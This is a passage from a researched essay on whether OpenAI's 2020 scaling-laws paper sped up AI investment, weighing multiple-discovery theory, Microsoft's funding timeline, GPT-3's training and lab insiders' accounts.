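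The 2019 findings also had a common source. Rosenfeld et al. and Komatsuzaki both name the Baidu paper as the work closest to their own, and Amodei had worked at Baidu. Several groups were therefore building on the same work, which would still have been public if OpenAI had published nothing. That makes a quick rediscovery in 2020 more likely.

### What the study of multiple discovery supports

Historians and sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" for a result that two or more people reach independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton took such cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators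 are paying attention to the problem.

According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist of science Robert Merton also defended the stronger claim that when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because the first publication forestalled the others. This could explain why nobody published an independent compute law after January 2020. A group halfway through the same experiment would have had to cite OpenAI, change its question or give up, and laboratories seldom announce the projects they drop.

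Merton's own statement of his theory is more careful than the argument often based on it, that no single paper can make much difference. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historical records list the people who succeeded, but usually omit how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton concluded that we do not know how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. We would need that number to estimate the wait for a second scaling paper.

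The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in the late 1970s that chance could account for much of the record of multiple discoveries. Suppose many people work on a problem and each has a small chance of solving it. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If problems average one solver each, 37 percent have no solver, 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. So there can be a long list of multiple discoveries even when more than a third of possible discoveries have not been made.

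Also, the recorded pairs are often not the same discovery. The 1922 list pairs Kant's 1755 account of how the solar system formed with Laplace's far more detailed one from 1796. A gap of 41 years between unequal theories is little help in estimating a wait measured in months. The scaling papers have the same problem. The MIT and OpenAI formulas agree closely on size and data, but counting them as one discovery ignores OpenAI's compute law and its much larger range of measurements.

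A list of examples cannot show how common rediscovery is, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody repeated. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports his tentative figures as 2 to 3 percent for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8 percent chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within ten years. At a constant rate, 8 percent a decade implies an average wait of about 120 years. But measured rates are low partly because publication removes the reason to repeat the work, and several groups were already working on scaling laws, so the wait for them would surely have been far shorter.

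Clancy finds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know to be big. It is doubtful that people saw scaling laws that way in 2019, since outsiders had taken so little notice of Baidu's work on them. People clearly did a year or two later, but by then OpenAI's own work had helped to change their minds.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier work, and concluded, as Merton had, that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. Their counts have a long tail of breakthroughs with many discoverers, which does not fit the Poisson model that Merton used. An average over all of science is therefore a poor guide to any one breakthrough. The method may count some false pairs, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same result.

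Merton's account of scientific genius may fit the scaling laws better than the lists of multiple discoveries do. He thought others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but only through the work of a considerable number of people, each finding a part. OpenAI's paper put in one place a law for data that Baidu had found, a joint formula that the MIT group found, and an allocation rule that Komatsuzaki had found at small scale. Without OpenAI, the parts might have kept appearing separately for a while before somebody combined them and tested them on large models.

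### A model of the wait

In a simple model, somebody outside OpenAI is equally likely to publish the missing result in any given month, however long the wait has already been. If we guess that the average wait is w months, the chance that nobody has published after t months is e^(−t/w).

If the average wait is six months, Rethink Priorities' estimate for a broader question, the chance that nobody has the result after 18 months is e^−3, or about 5 percent. The table shows how much this chance depends on the average wait.

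| Average wait | Nobody after 6 months | Nobody after 12 months | Nobody after 18 months | Nobody after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% |
| 24 months | 78% | 61% | 47% | 37% |

Someone who says that others would have found the laws "within months" and someone who thinks it could easily have taken two years may disagree only about the average wait, which depends on how many groups were trying. If six groups would each have taken three years on average, the average wait for the first to succeed would be six months. If only three were really working on the problem, it would be a year.

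The historical record somewhat favors the rows with longer average waits. OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019, and no outside group published a compute law for language models in the next eleven months. The chance of such a gap would have been 16 percent if the average wait had already been six months, and 63 percent if it had been 24 months. But these figures assume a constant rate of discovery, which is the model's least realistic assumption. The rate was probably rising during 2019 as more people trained large Transformers and as the MIT paper came out.

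The lack of an independent discovery after January 2020 is even weaker evidence. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about mathematicians who prove the same theorem at nearly the same time, notes that a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. If news of the scaling laws took three months to spread, and the average wait for a rediscovery was six months, the chance of no independent second paper would be e^−0.5, or 61 percent. So even if rediscovery was close, the most likely outcome was that no independent paper would appear.

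The importance of the average wait for a rediscovery also depends on GPT-3. If OpenAI had withheld only the January paper, the GPT-3 paper would have ended the wait within four months. Under the model, the expected delay is then 2.9 months if the average wait is six months and 3.7 months if it is 24, so the choice between the rows hardly matters. It matters a great deal if OpenAI never made the measurements and GPT-3 did not appear in May either, because the wait then has no four-month limit.

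These figures all apply to the finding, and the date of the spending could move by more or less. If a company needs a year to go from reading about scaling laws to training a large model, whenever the laws are discovered, a six-month delay in the finding delays the model by six months. But the second discoverers might have been a university group with small models and no GPT-3 to demonstrate their theory. Merton pointed out that scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, and Baidu's law had already gone largely unused for two years. In that case the spending would have slipped by longer than the finding did. If executives were instead waiting to see what a very large model could do, an earlier or later paper about loss curves might not have changed the date of the spending at all.

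## When the money for large models was committed

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before OpenAI published its scaling laws paper, so the paper cannot have caused that investment. OpenAI's unpublished results could have. Most of the money for large models came much later, after GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | OpenAI researchers show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 |
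| June 2019 | Two Microsoft executives ask the board for $1 billion |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces the investment |
| By about January 2020 | Microsoft and OpenAI finish a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs |
| Between October 2019 and April 2020 | OpenAI trains GPT-3 |
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes the scaling laws paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to outside developers through an online interface (API) |
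| March 2021 | Microsoft commits up to $2 billion more, without announcing it |
| April 2022 | Microsoft is preparing to invest a further $10 billion |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests the $10 billion |
| April to June 2024 | Microsoft's capital spending reaches $19 billion in one quarter |

### Why Microsoft paid in 2019

Microsoft had refused OpenAI a very large machine two years earlier. The best record of this is in documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them. In June 2017 Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella the cost "frankly makes it a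 non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google.

Microsoft was no more enthusiastic the following January. OpenAI had asked for another $35 million to $50 million in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In emails quoted in PC Gamer, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that artificial general intelligence was close and wasn't sure what the company would get for the extra money.

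Less than 18 months later, Scott was asking for at least 20 times as much. By then OpenAI had turned from games to language models, and Google was using language models in its products. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) told Nadella and Gates on June 12 that he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI laboratories while they were competing at games. He became "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of Google's BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Meanwhile, models like BERT had improved Google Search by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

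Nadella seems to have made up his mind before this exchange, although Confino (2024) says it started Microsoft's investment in AI. He forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". The journalist Karen Hao also reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Nadella and Scott already supported an investment that spring.

The readable parts of Scott's email mention neither GPT-2 nor any scaling curve. This is only weak evidence that these played no part, because most of the four-page email is blacked out, including two entire pages. The email also became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, where the lawyers were most interested in what Microsoft wrote about Google.

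In a memo to Microsoft's board from the same month, Scott and Hood gave similar reasons for approving the $1 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had achieved with its own training systems. He thought catching up alone would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the talent and experience. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. This last reason doesn't depend on a power law, because Microsoft would have learned how to build large training clusters even if OpenAI's models had disappointed.

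The terms also reduced Microsoft's risk. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure and develop supercomputing technology with Microsoft. So Microsoft stood to get some of its money back as cloud revenue, and Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure would earn Microsoft far more than its capped return on the investment.

Gates was the main doubter. Hao writes that OpenAI's work on Dota 2 and a robotic hand did not impress him, and that he wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific concepts and answer questions. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which could summarize documents and answer some questions. By Hao's account, the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

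Nadella remembers Gates as less persuaded, and recalls him expecting Microsoft to "burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). In a deposition for the Musk case, Nadella said that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. Gates may have stopped objecting without changing his view. Nadella also testified that he and Scott had driven the decision because they found OpenAI's work on Transformers and GPT-style language models more promising than other approaches.

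| Date | Document | Reasons for or against paying |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Zander's email to Nadella | Cost, weighed against publicity for Azure |
| January 2018 | Emails among Microsoft executives | Doubts about OpenAI's research; fear of losing it to Amazon |
| June 12, 2019 | Scott's email to Nadella and Gates | Google's lead in language models and infrastructure |
| June 2019 | Memo to Microsoft's board | Google's lead; missing talent; a demanding customer for Azure |
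| July 14, 2019 | Hood's email to Nadella and others | Azure revenue |
| Years later | Nadella's deposition | The promise of Transformers and GPT-style models |

None of the published passages from these documents mentions scaling curves, and only the deposition names the GPT models. But the selection is skewed, because Musk's lawyers chose most of the exhibits to show that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission and had little reason to look for charts of loss against compute.

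### What Scott and Nadella say now

Both men have since given scaling more credit. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Scott says that before the first deal OpenAI had "a very principled analysis" of how language models became more broadly useful as they grew, and experiments that confirmed its forecasts. An investor could see what the next test would cost, and GPT-3 then came out "on forecast".

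This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's measurements reached an investor before the money was committed, but it doesn't show that Scott saw the formulas OpenAI later published. He was describing how one model could come to do many jobs, whereas Kaplan and colleagues predicted loss. He also says that Google's BERT paper had strengthened his belief in 2018 that Microsoft must take AI more seriously. By that account, OpenAI's analysis helped him choose where to invest after he had already decided to spend more on AI.

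Nadella's recollections are harder to reconcile with the dates. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he traces his interest to getting "excited by the scaling laws paper", and connects this with OpenAI's plan to put a lot of compute into Transformers. The automatic transcript attributes these words to an interviewer, but they answer a question put to Nadella. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), an unsigned summary of another interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the paper to Nadella in 2019.

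OpenAI hadn't published the paper by then. Altman may have brought a draft or some internal charts, or Nadella may have attached the name of a famous paper to a more general pitch. The summary is weak evidence for either explanation. It wrongly lists Ilya Sutskever as a co-author of the paper, and it dates $13.5 billion of Microsoft's spending to before ChatGPT, although the $10 billion investment came afterwards.

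In a 2024 interview with Stratechery, Nadella said that the unconventional bet in 2019 was to "throw a lot of compute" at the problem, and that OpenAI believed in this more strongly than anyone else, including people at Microsoft. OnMSFT quotes him telling WIRED that he became a believer when OpenAI went from "GPT 2.5 to 3". Microsoft had already invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI by then, so he apparently invested before he was fully convinced.

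If Altman did show Nadella unpublished curves, the measurements may have helped raise the $1 billion, even though they were published too late to do so. OpenAI could have made them before the investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalls measuring the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and OpenAI could afford many such runs without Microsoft. But Google's lead, a working GPT-2 and the prospect of Azure revenue also gave Microsoft reasons to invest, and those might have been enough.

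### When OpenAI trained GPT-3

Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, three months before it published the scaling laws. The trial coverage suggests a later date. GeekWire reports that Microsoft and OpenAI built their first supercomputer within six months of the July deal, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. If OpenAI waited for the whole machine and building it took the full six months, training began around the time the paper came out.

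Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, reports that the machine had 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. Hao reports that the GPUs were Nvidia V100s and that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3. Nvidia rated the V100 at up to 125 trillion operations per second for the kind of arithmetic used in training. At a quarter of that speed, 10,000 V100s would have completed GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations in about 12 days, and a third of them would have taken about five weeks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* says that OpenAI used part of a Microsoft cluster, so OpenAI may not have had to wait for the rest of it.

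If training had ended in October 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to install thousands of chips and complete the run within about three months of announcing their deal. Training is very unlikely to have ended after April 2020, because OpenAI needed at least a month or so to test the model and write a long paper before late May. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months sooner, which suggests that training ended in 2019, but this estimate presumably rests on the same guess about the training date. Training seems most likely to have ended around the turn of the year.

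The exact month doesn't affect what would have happened if the paper had not been published, because OpenAI's staff had the scaling curves anyway and Microsoft had already agreed to pay for the computers.

The scaling curves were probably ready when OpenAI decided how large to make GPT-3, since Kaplan and colleagues say they finished their work before the MIT-led paper appeared that September. Without the curves, Microsoft might well have built the supercomputer anyway, because it had other reasons to, but OpenAI could have used it differently. It could have trained several smaller language models, or divided the chips among language, robotics and games. The measurements may therefore have mattered more for how OpenAI used the machine than for whether it got one.

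### Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3 in September 2020, and in March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI. The 2019 agreement already included an option to invest a second billion, so the new commitment went at most $1 billion beyond what the two companies had foreseen before GPT-3 existed. Because Microsoft didn't disclose the 2021 round until January 2023, executives at other companies couldn't take it before then as a sign that an informed investor had seen GPT-3 and wanted to invest more.

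The next round was five times as large, and Microsoft was working on it well before ChatGPT. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer produced an email Nadella wrote in April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. According to GeekWire, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software of its first personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own researchers would have to go without. The reported part of the email is about dependence on a partner and contains nothing about scaling curves.

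Two years after the GPT-3 paper, Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, also wanted evidence that customers would pay, which loss curves couldn't provide. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, recorded a target of $100 million in revenue for 2022. According to her deposition in the Musk case, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach that target to justify an investment of as much as $10 billion.

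Hao dates the wider industry's new interest in large language models to the GPT-3 API in June 2020, five months after the scaling laws paper. Executives at most of the large companies still declined to make them a priority:

- At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, proposed pooling the computing power of separate language and multimodal projects to train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them.
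- DeepMind did move resources into language models after GPT-3, as Geoffrey Irving had urged in a memo when he arrived from OpenAI.
- Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, asked for computing power on OpenAI's scale. Their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers pooled what they had. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, thought that scaling alone would soon reach its limits.
- Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research programs but did not drop other projects to make room for them.

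Hao concludes that no other company fully committed money to scaling until after ChatGPT, and she disputes OpenAI's claim that someone else would soon have done the same. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without explaining what the technology would be good for. Kaplan and colleagues had not answered that question, and GPT-3 provided only part of the answer.

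Her account is mainly about executives and strategy, but a laboratory could follow OpenAI without changing its strategy. Rethink Priorities estimates the compute cost of a GPT-3-like model at between $1 million and $10 million, which the research arm of a large company could often find in its existing budget. DeepMind could therefore have Gopher by December 2020, while Google's leaders were still turning down Dean's plan. GPT-3 seems to have persuaded research managers to spend millions of dollars on large models, but few chief executives to spend billions.

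Research besides the scaling laws also made a case for large models. According to GeekWire's history of AI at Microsoft, a 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard helped convince Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network that fits its training data needs far more parameters if it is also to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The proof gave a theoretical reason, independent of OpenAI's curves, to build very large networks. Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, calls the paper a "major, major moment", though he has an interest in crediting his own laboratory. By 2021, GPT-3 had also made Microsoft's leaders more receptive to arguments for larger models.

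### After ChatGPT

Microsoft completed its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023. GeekWire reports that negotiations had begun in the summer of 2022, so OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30 cannot be the reason Microsoft started talking. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and it may have removed the last doubts, improved OpenAI's terms or hurried the signing.

Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the return the company hoped for. The target comes from planning documents from early 2023, including a memo to the board from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The trial coverage describes a forecast of profit rather than model performance.

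The sums soon became much larger. In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Microsoft's capital spending reached a record $19 billion, most of it for cloud computing and AI. This was more than it had committed to OpenAI in four years. At the trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put its total spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion by June 2026, including investments, infrastructure and hosting. About three years after ChatGPT, an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast told Nadella that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would be $500 billion the following year.

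Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, thinks OpenAI's success brought billions of dollars to its competitors because it showed what was possible. The timing fits Hao's account. Some companies held back for two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, then changed their plans soon after ChatGPT's release.

Much of this later spending would have little to do with scaling laws even if every executive had read the paper. Training a model and running it for customers both take chips, and Kaplan and colleagues' formulas cover only training. Early in 2023, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI needed more computers to serve those people, whether or not its next model was larger. Scott has predicted that demand for running models will soon far exceed demand for training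 them.

### Assigning the money

Microsoft's first $1 billion, the supercomputer and GPT-3 cannot be credited to the publication of the scaling laws. Publication probably made little difference to Microsoft's later $12 billion either, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and could judge the models for itself. That leaves the money other companies spent on large models before ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities counts nine GPT-3-like models between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. At $1 million to $10 million each, their compute would have cost $9 million to $90 million in total. Salaries, failed runs and new machines would raise that figure. Only part of this spending can be credited to the January paper, because the developers had also seen GPT-3.

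Going by the dates, the scaling measurements could have had more influence than the paper itself. At most, they could account for all of Microsoft's first $1 billion, if Microsoft would have refused to invest without OpenAI's forecasts. A much smaller share is more likely, because the 2019 documents show that Microsoft was afraid of Google and wanted a demanding customer for its cloud.

GPT-3 is the most likely cause of the 2021 commitment of up to $2 billion, except for whatever Microsoft would have invested anyway under its 2019 option. It probably also helped start the talks over the $10 billion, along with OpenAI's growing revenue and the models that followed GPT-3. ChatGPT came out after those talks had started and just before the investment rush in which most of the hundreds of billions of dollars was committed.

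These shares can understate the importance of the scaling work, because one event can bring the next one forward. Suppose the measurements led OpenAI to build GPT-3 six months sooner, and that this brought ChatGPT forward by six months. The boom would then have started six months early, even if no investor in 2023 had heard of a scaling law. Once spending reached $500 billion a year, companies would have spent about $250 billion more by any given date than they otherwise would have. But if OpenAI would have built GPT-3 at the same time anyway, because it had the chips and a successful GPT-2, the scaling work would have had no effect through this route. The order of events fits both possibilities, so deciding between them requires knowing why OpenAI chose to build so large a model.

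## What people inside the laboratories say

Judging by what people at OpenAI have said since, its leaders already favored very large models before Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves, and the curves probably made them bolder. DeepMind was already enlarging its language models when GPT-3 appeared. People in the field say GPT-3 gave other laboratories anything from an extra push to a speedup of about a year. None of them gives a separate figure for the effect of the January 2020 paper.

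Most of this testimony dates from 2022 or later, when people already knew that large models had worked and could easily remember an old hunch as a conviction. A few statements from 2019 and 2020 deserve more weight because the speakers did not yet know how things would turn out.

### How Amodei came to believe in scale

Dario Amodei traces the idea of scaling to his first job in AI. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that Andrew Ng's group at Baidu asked him to make the best speech recognizer he could. Baidu had plenty of recordings and GPUs. From about 2014 he tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and using new recordings instead of repeating old ones, and the results followed very consistent patterns. He calls this beginner's luck. He says a young academic has to come up with something clever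 and new, while he was free to change these variables and see what happened.

At first he assumed the pattern held only for speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". He took this to mean that what he had seen in speech was general. Over the next few years he found the same pattern in Dota and robotics. Many colleagues thought robotics was a counterexample because data was scarce, but he saw the usual improvement within the data they had.

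Amodei also wrote the idea down in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he describes in Patel's later interview with him, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He argued that clever new methods matter much less than about seven basic things, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a goal that a system can keep getting better at however large it grows. The rest concerned keeping the calculations numerically stable. As he describes it, the hypothesis was about AI in general and contained no formula. It could have encouraged OpenAI to build a large model, but OpenAI couldn't have used it to predict the model's loss.

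The date may be wrong. Amodei says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-1 until June 2018. He may have written it while his colleagues were still working on GPT-1, or he may be misremembering the year. The discrepancy matters because this dispute is about months.

The early GPT models seem to have persuaded Amodei about language in particular. He told Patel in 2023 that GPT-1 convinced him because, with a little extra training, it could do many tasks besides predicting text. That September, the investor Anjney Midha asked him what had given him so much confidence in the first scaling-law experiments. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), he credits GPT-2. Given five English sentences with French translations and a sixth without one, GPT-2 produced a terrible translation of the sixth, but it had followed the pattern. Amodei's group thought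 this ability would improve with size, though some people saw just a bad translator. He was speaking off the cuff, but his answer suggests that a demonstration may have impressed him more than a scaling curve did, which is surprising given that he guided the scaling paper.

Amodei was also less certain in 2019 than his account of the earlier years implies. He told Patel in 2026 that when he first saw the scaling that year, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that it would lead where he hoped. Anthropic likewise recalls that in 2019 it still seemed that logical reasoning and long-term memory might block progress. Even after GPT-3, Amodei wondered whether OpenAI should spend its compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, rather than on larger models. A good forecast is more useful to someone with such doubts than to someone already convinced,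 so the measurements may have mattered to him after all.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, Amodei said that he and his future co-founders were "among the first to recognize" the scaling laws, and stressed how unlikely the idea had seemed. Given Baidu's earlier work, the claim is fairer for compute than for scaling in general. Amodei also benefits from the claim. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Four of the seven co-wrote the scaling paper, and a reputation for foresight is valuable to them.

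But the claim also weakens their best defense against the charge that they sped up AI, because if hardly anyone else believed in scaling in 2019, others would have taken longer to act on it.

### A safety team's forecast

Amodei's team wanted larger models partly to test a way of training language models with human judgments. He and several colleagues had described the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2017. People compare two of a system's attempts at a task, and training steers the system toward the kind they prefer. The first experiments taught a simulated figure to do backflips. GPT-1 was too limited for Amodei to try the method on language, and in 2019 he told Karen Hao that he needed a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation" about human values.

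Amodei called this "the whole reason for scaling these models up" in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company later published. His remark to Hao shows that Anthropic did not invent the motive afterwards. But "the whole reason" is surely too strong, because Hao reports that after GPT-2 Amodei also came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence.

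Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the scaling work came out of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. Its members thought that forecasting AI trends would help persuade people to take both the team and AI safety seriously. Amodei agreed. Anthropic says an earlier forecasting project had found that the compute used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year.

If the team wanted its forecast to convince the wider field, keeping the curves private would have defeated part of its purpose, so the scenario in which it never published them is less realistic than it sounds. If it mainly wanted to convince colleagues at OpenAI, it could have done so without a public paper. Either way, a chart that shows worried readers how quickly AI will improve also shows developers how much they would gain from a larger computer.

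Hao describes how OpenAI then decided to build GPT-3. Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, to give itself time to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up. When he proposed using all 10,000 of Microsoft's new GPUs at once, many colleagues thought the idea absurd. At the time, a training run on a few dozen chips was still considered large. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

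Amodei won because other OpenAI leaders supported him. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling Transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to keep raising the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Amodei gave a similar account to the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, although many others at the company did not.

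Sutskever, Brockman and Altman could all have wanted a giant model without seeing a fitted power law. So OpenAI would probably have built a model much larger than GPT-2 even if Kaplan's team had never run its experiments, though the researchers who wanted to scale up in smaller steps might have persuaded the company to spend some months on an intermediate model first.

### DeepMind and Google before GPT-3

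Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that Irving soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued for scaling large language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. DeepMind's staff could thus have read an insider's argument for scaling before OpenAI published its scaling curves in January 2020. Hao mentions no measurements in the memo, so DeepMind could still have got those from the paper.

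Irving later told Ben Cottier that the people behind Gopher had "already started LLM scaleup" soon after he arrived. They wanted language models for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, including schemes in which people and models communicate. He also said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Irving was the last author of the Gopher paper and knew the project well. Any bias he has is presumably toward showing that DeepMind had its own plans, which makes the credit he gives GPT-3 more believable. He did not say whether the push came from early inside knowledge, the published paper or the later publicity. Although the team had already started scaling up, it might have stopped well short of Gopher's 280 billion parameters without that push.

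Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models such as BERT, told Cottier she didn't think GPT-3 had surprised leading researchers, though she found it "impressive from an engineering point of view". She said somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, but she couldn't guess when. Google had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have made such a model a priority.

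Only one of the three suggested a length of time. This unnamed researcher, who had trained language models at an AI safety laboratory, thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories toward large models about a year early. The researcher told Cottier that several groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, but that not everyone saw that scale was the main ingredient. The estimate was an offhand guess, and because the researcher is anonymous, readers can't judge what he or she knew about other companies' plans.

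These accounts can be reconciled. Engineers like Turc already knew that larger models worked better and would have learned little from GPT-3's size. The people who allocated computers had to decide whether a tenfold jump was worth more than a dozen smaller projects, and they may have needed more convincing. A researcher could have used the January paper to persuade them, since it forecast the gain, but neither Irving nor Turc mentions anyone doing so.

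### What secrecy could have achieved

OpenAI held back GPT-3 for a while. A senior employee told Toby Shevlane that the model "existed for a long time before the paper came out", and that delaying the paper was one thing OpenAI could do about the risks of advanced AI. But the employee thought the delay was too short to matter, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count". OpenAI also tried to avoid hype. Its researchers discussed the model's weaknesses at length, and the company skipped the blog post that usually went with a major result.

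The same employee described the strain of waiting when another group might publish first. OpenAI had more time than it feared. The next comparable model to be announced was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, a year after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not announce it for about 12 months. OpenAI could probably have delayed GPT-3 for several more months without losing credit for it, although nobody there could have known that.

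Keeping a finished model secret is easier than keeping people from learning that the approach works. Amodei took what he had seen at Baidu to Google Brain and then to OpenAI. Irving took the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind. At the end of 2020 Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic, so a second company would have known about the scaling laws by then even if OpenAI had not published them. At least two developers at leading laboratories agreed with Cottier that news of unpublished work also sometimes leaks between peers. About 11 months before OpenAI announced its image generator, DALL-E, Hao wrote about a secret project at the company that combined images and text.

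Laboratories can keep technical details secret more easily than the fact that a larger model worked. OpenAI never explained or released the software it used to train GPT-3. Researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere later had to work out how to train such models efficiently across thousands of GPUs, and published their methods in 2021. Departing staff still remember that a larger model worked, even if the laboratory forbids them to take code or charts.

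If OpenAI had kept the scaling curves private, DeepMind would have lacked some precise numbers but would still have had Irving and his memo. A laboratory that had hired nobody from OpenAI would have missed more, but how much that mattered would have depended on whether its leaders would have acted on the curves.

### Was scaling inevitable?

The people who scaled up GPT at OpenAI expected another company to build similar models soon if they held back. Models were already growing every few months, the Transformer was public, and Google had invented it and owned more than enough computers. On this view, refusing to build GPT-3 would have let a less careful developer take the lead and delayed progress only slightly.

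Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety advocate who has criticized Anthropic at length, replies that no other company was prepared to train Transformers on text at that scale. He cites Google's rejection of Jeff Dean's plan as evidence. He also thinks that if Amodei's team had not enlarged GPT-2, Microsoft might have withheld its $1 billion, leaving OpenAI unable to pay for GPT-3. He estimates that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

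Hao, who also rejects the inevitability argument, credits OpenAI's unusual mixture of billionaire backing, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

Both critics are right that owning enough computers is different from being willing to use them. But Ellen overstates Google's reluctance, since its chatbot Meena had already used about a third of GPT-3's compute. He also says Google avoided training on copyrighted text, yet it trained BERT partly on thousands of novels. DeepMind's early start, which Irving described, is further evidence that OpenAI was not alone. Ellen calls his essay a countercase, not a balanced analysis, and his figure of a few years is a guess. That figure also covers the effect of all of OpenAI's work, including GPT-2, GPT-3, the API and ChatGPT, and the January paper could account for only a small part of it.

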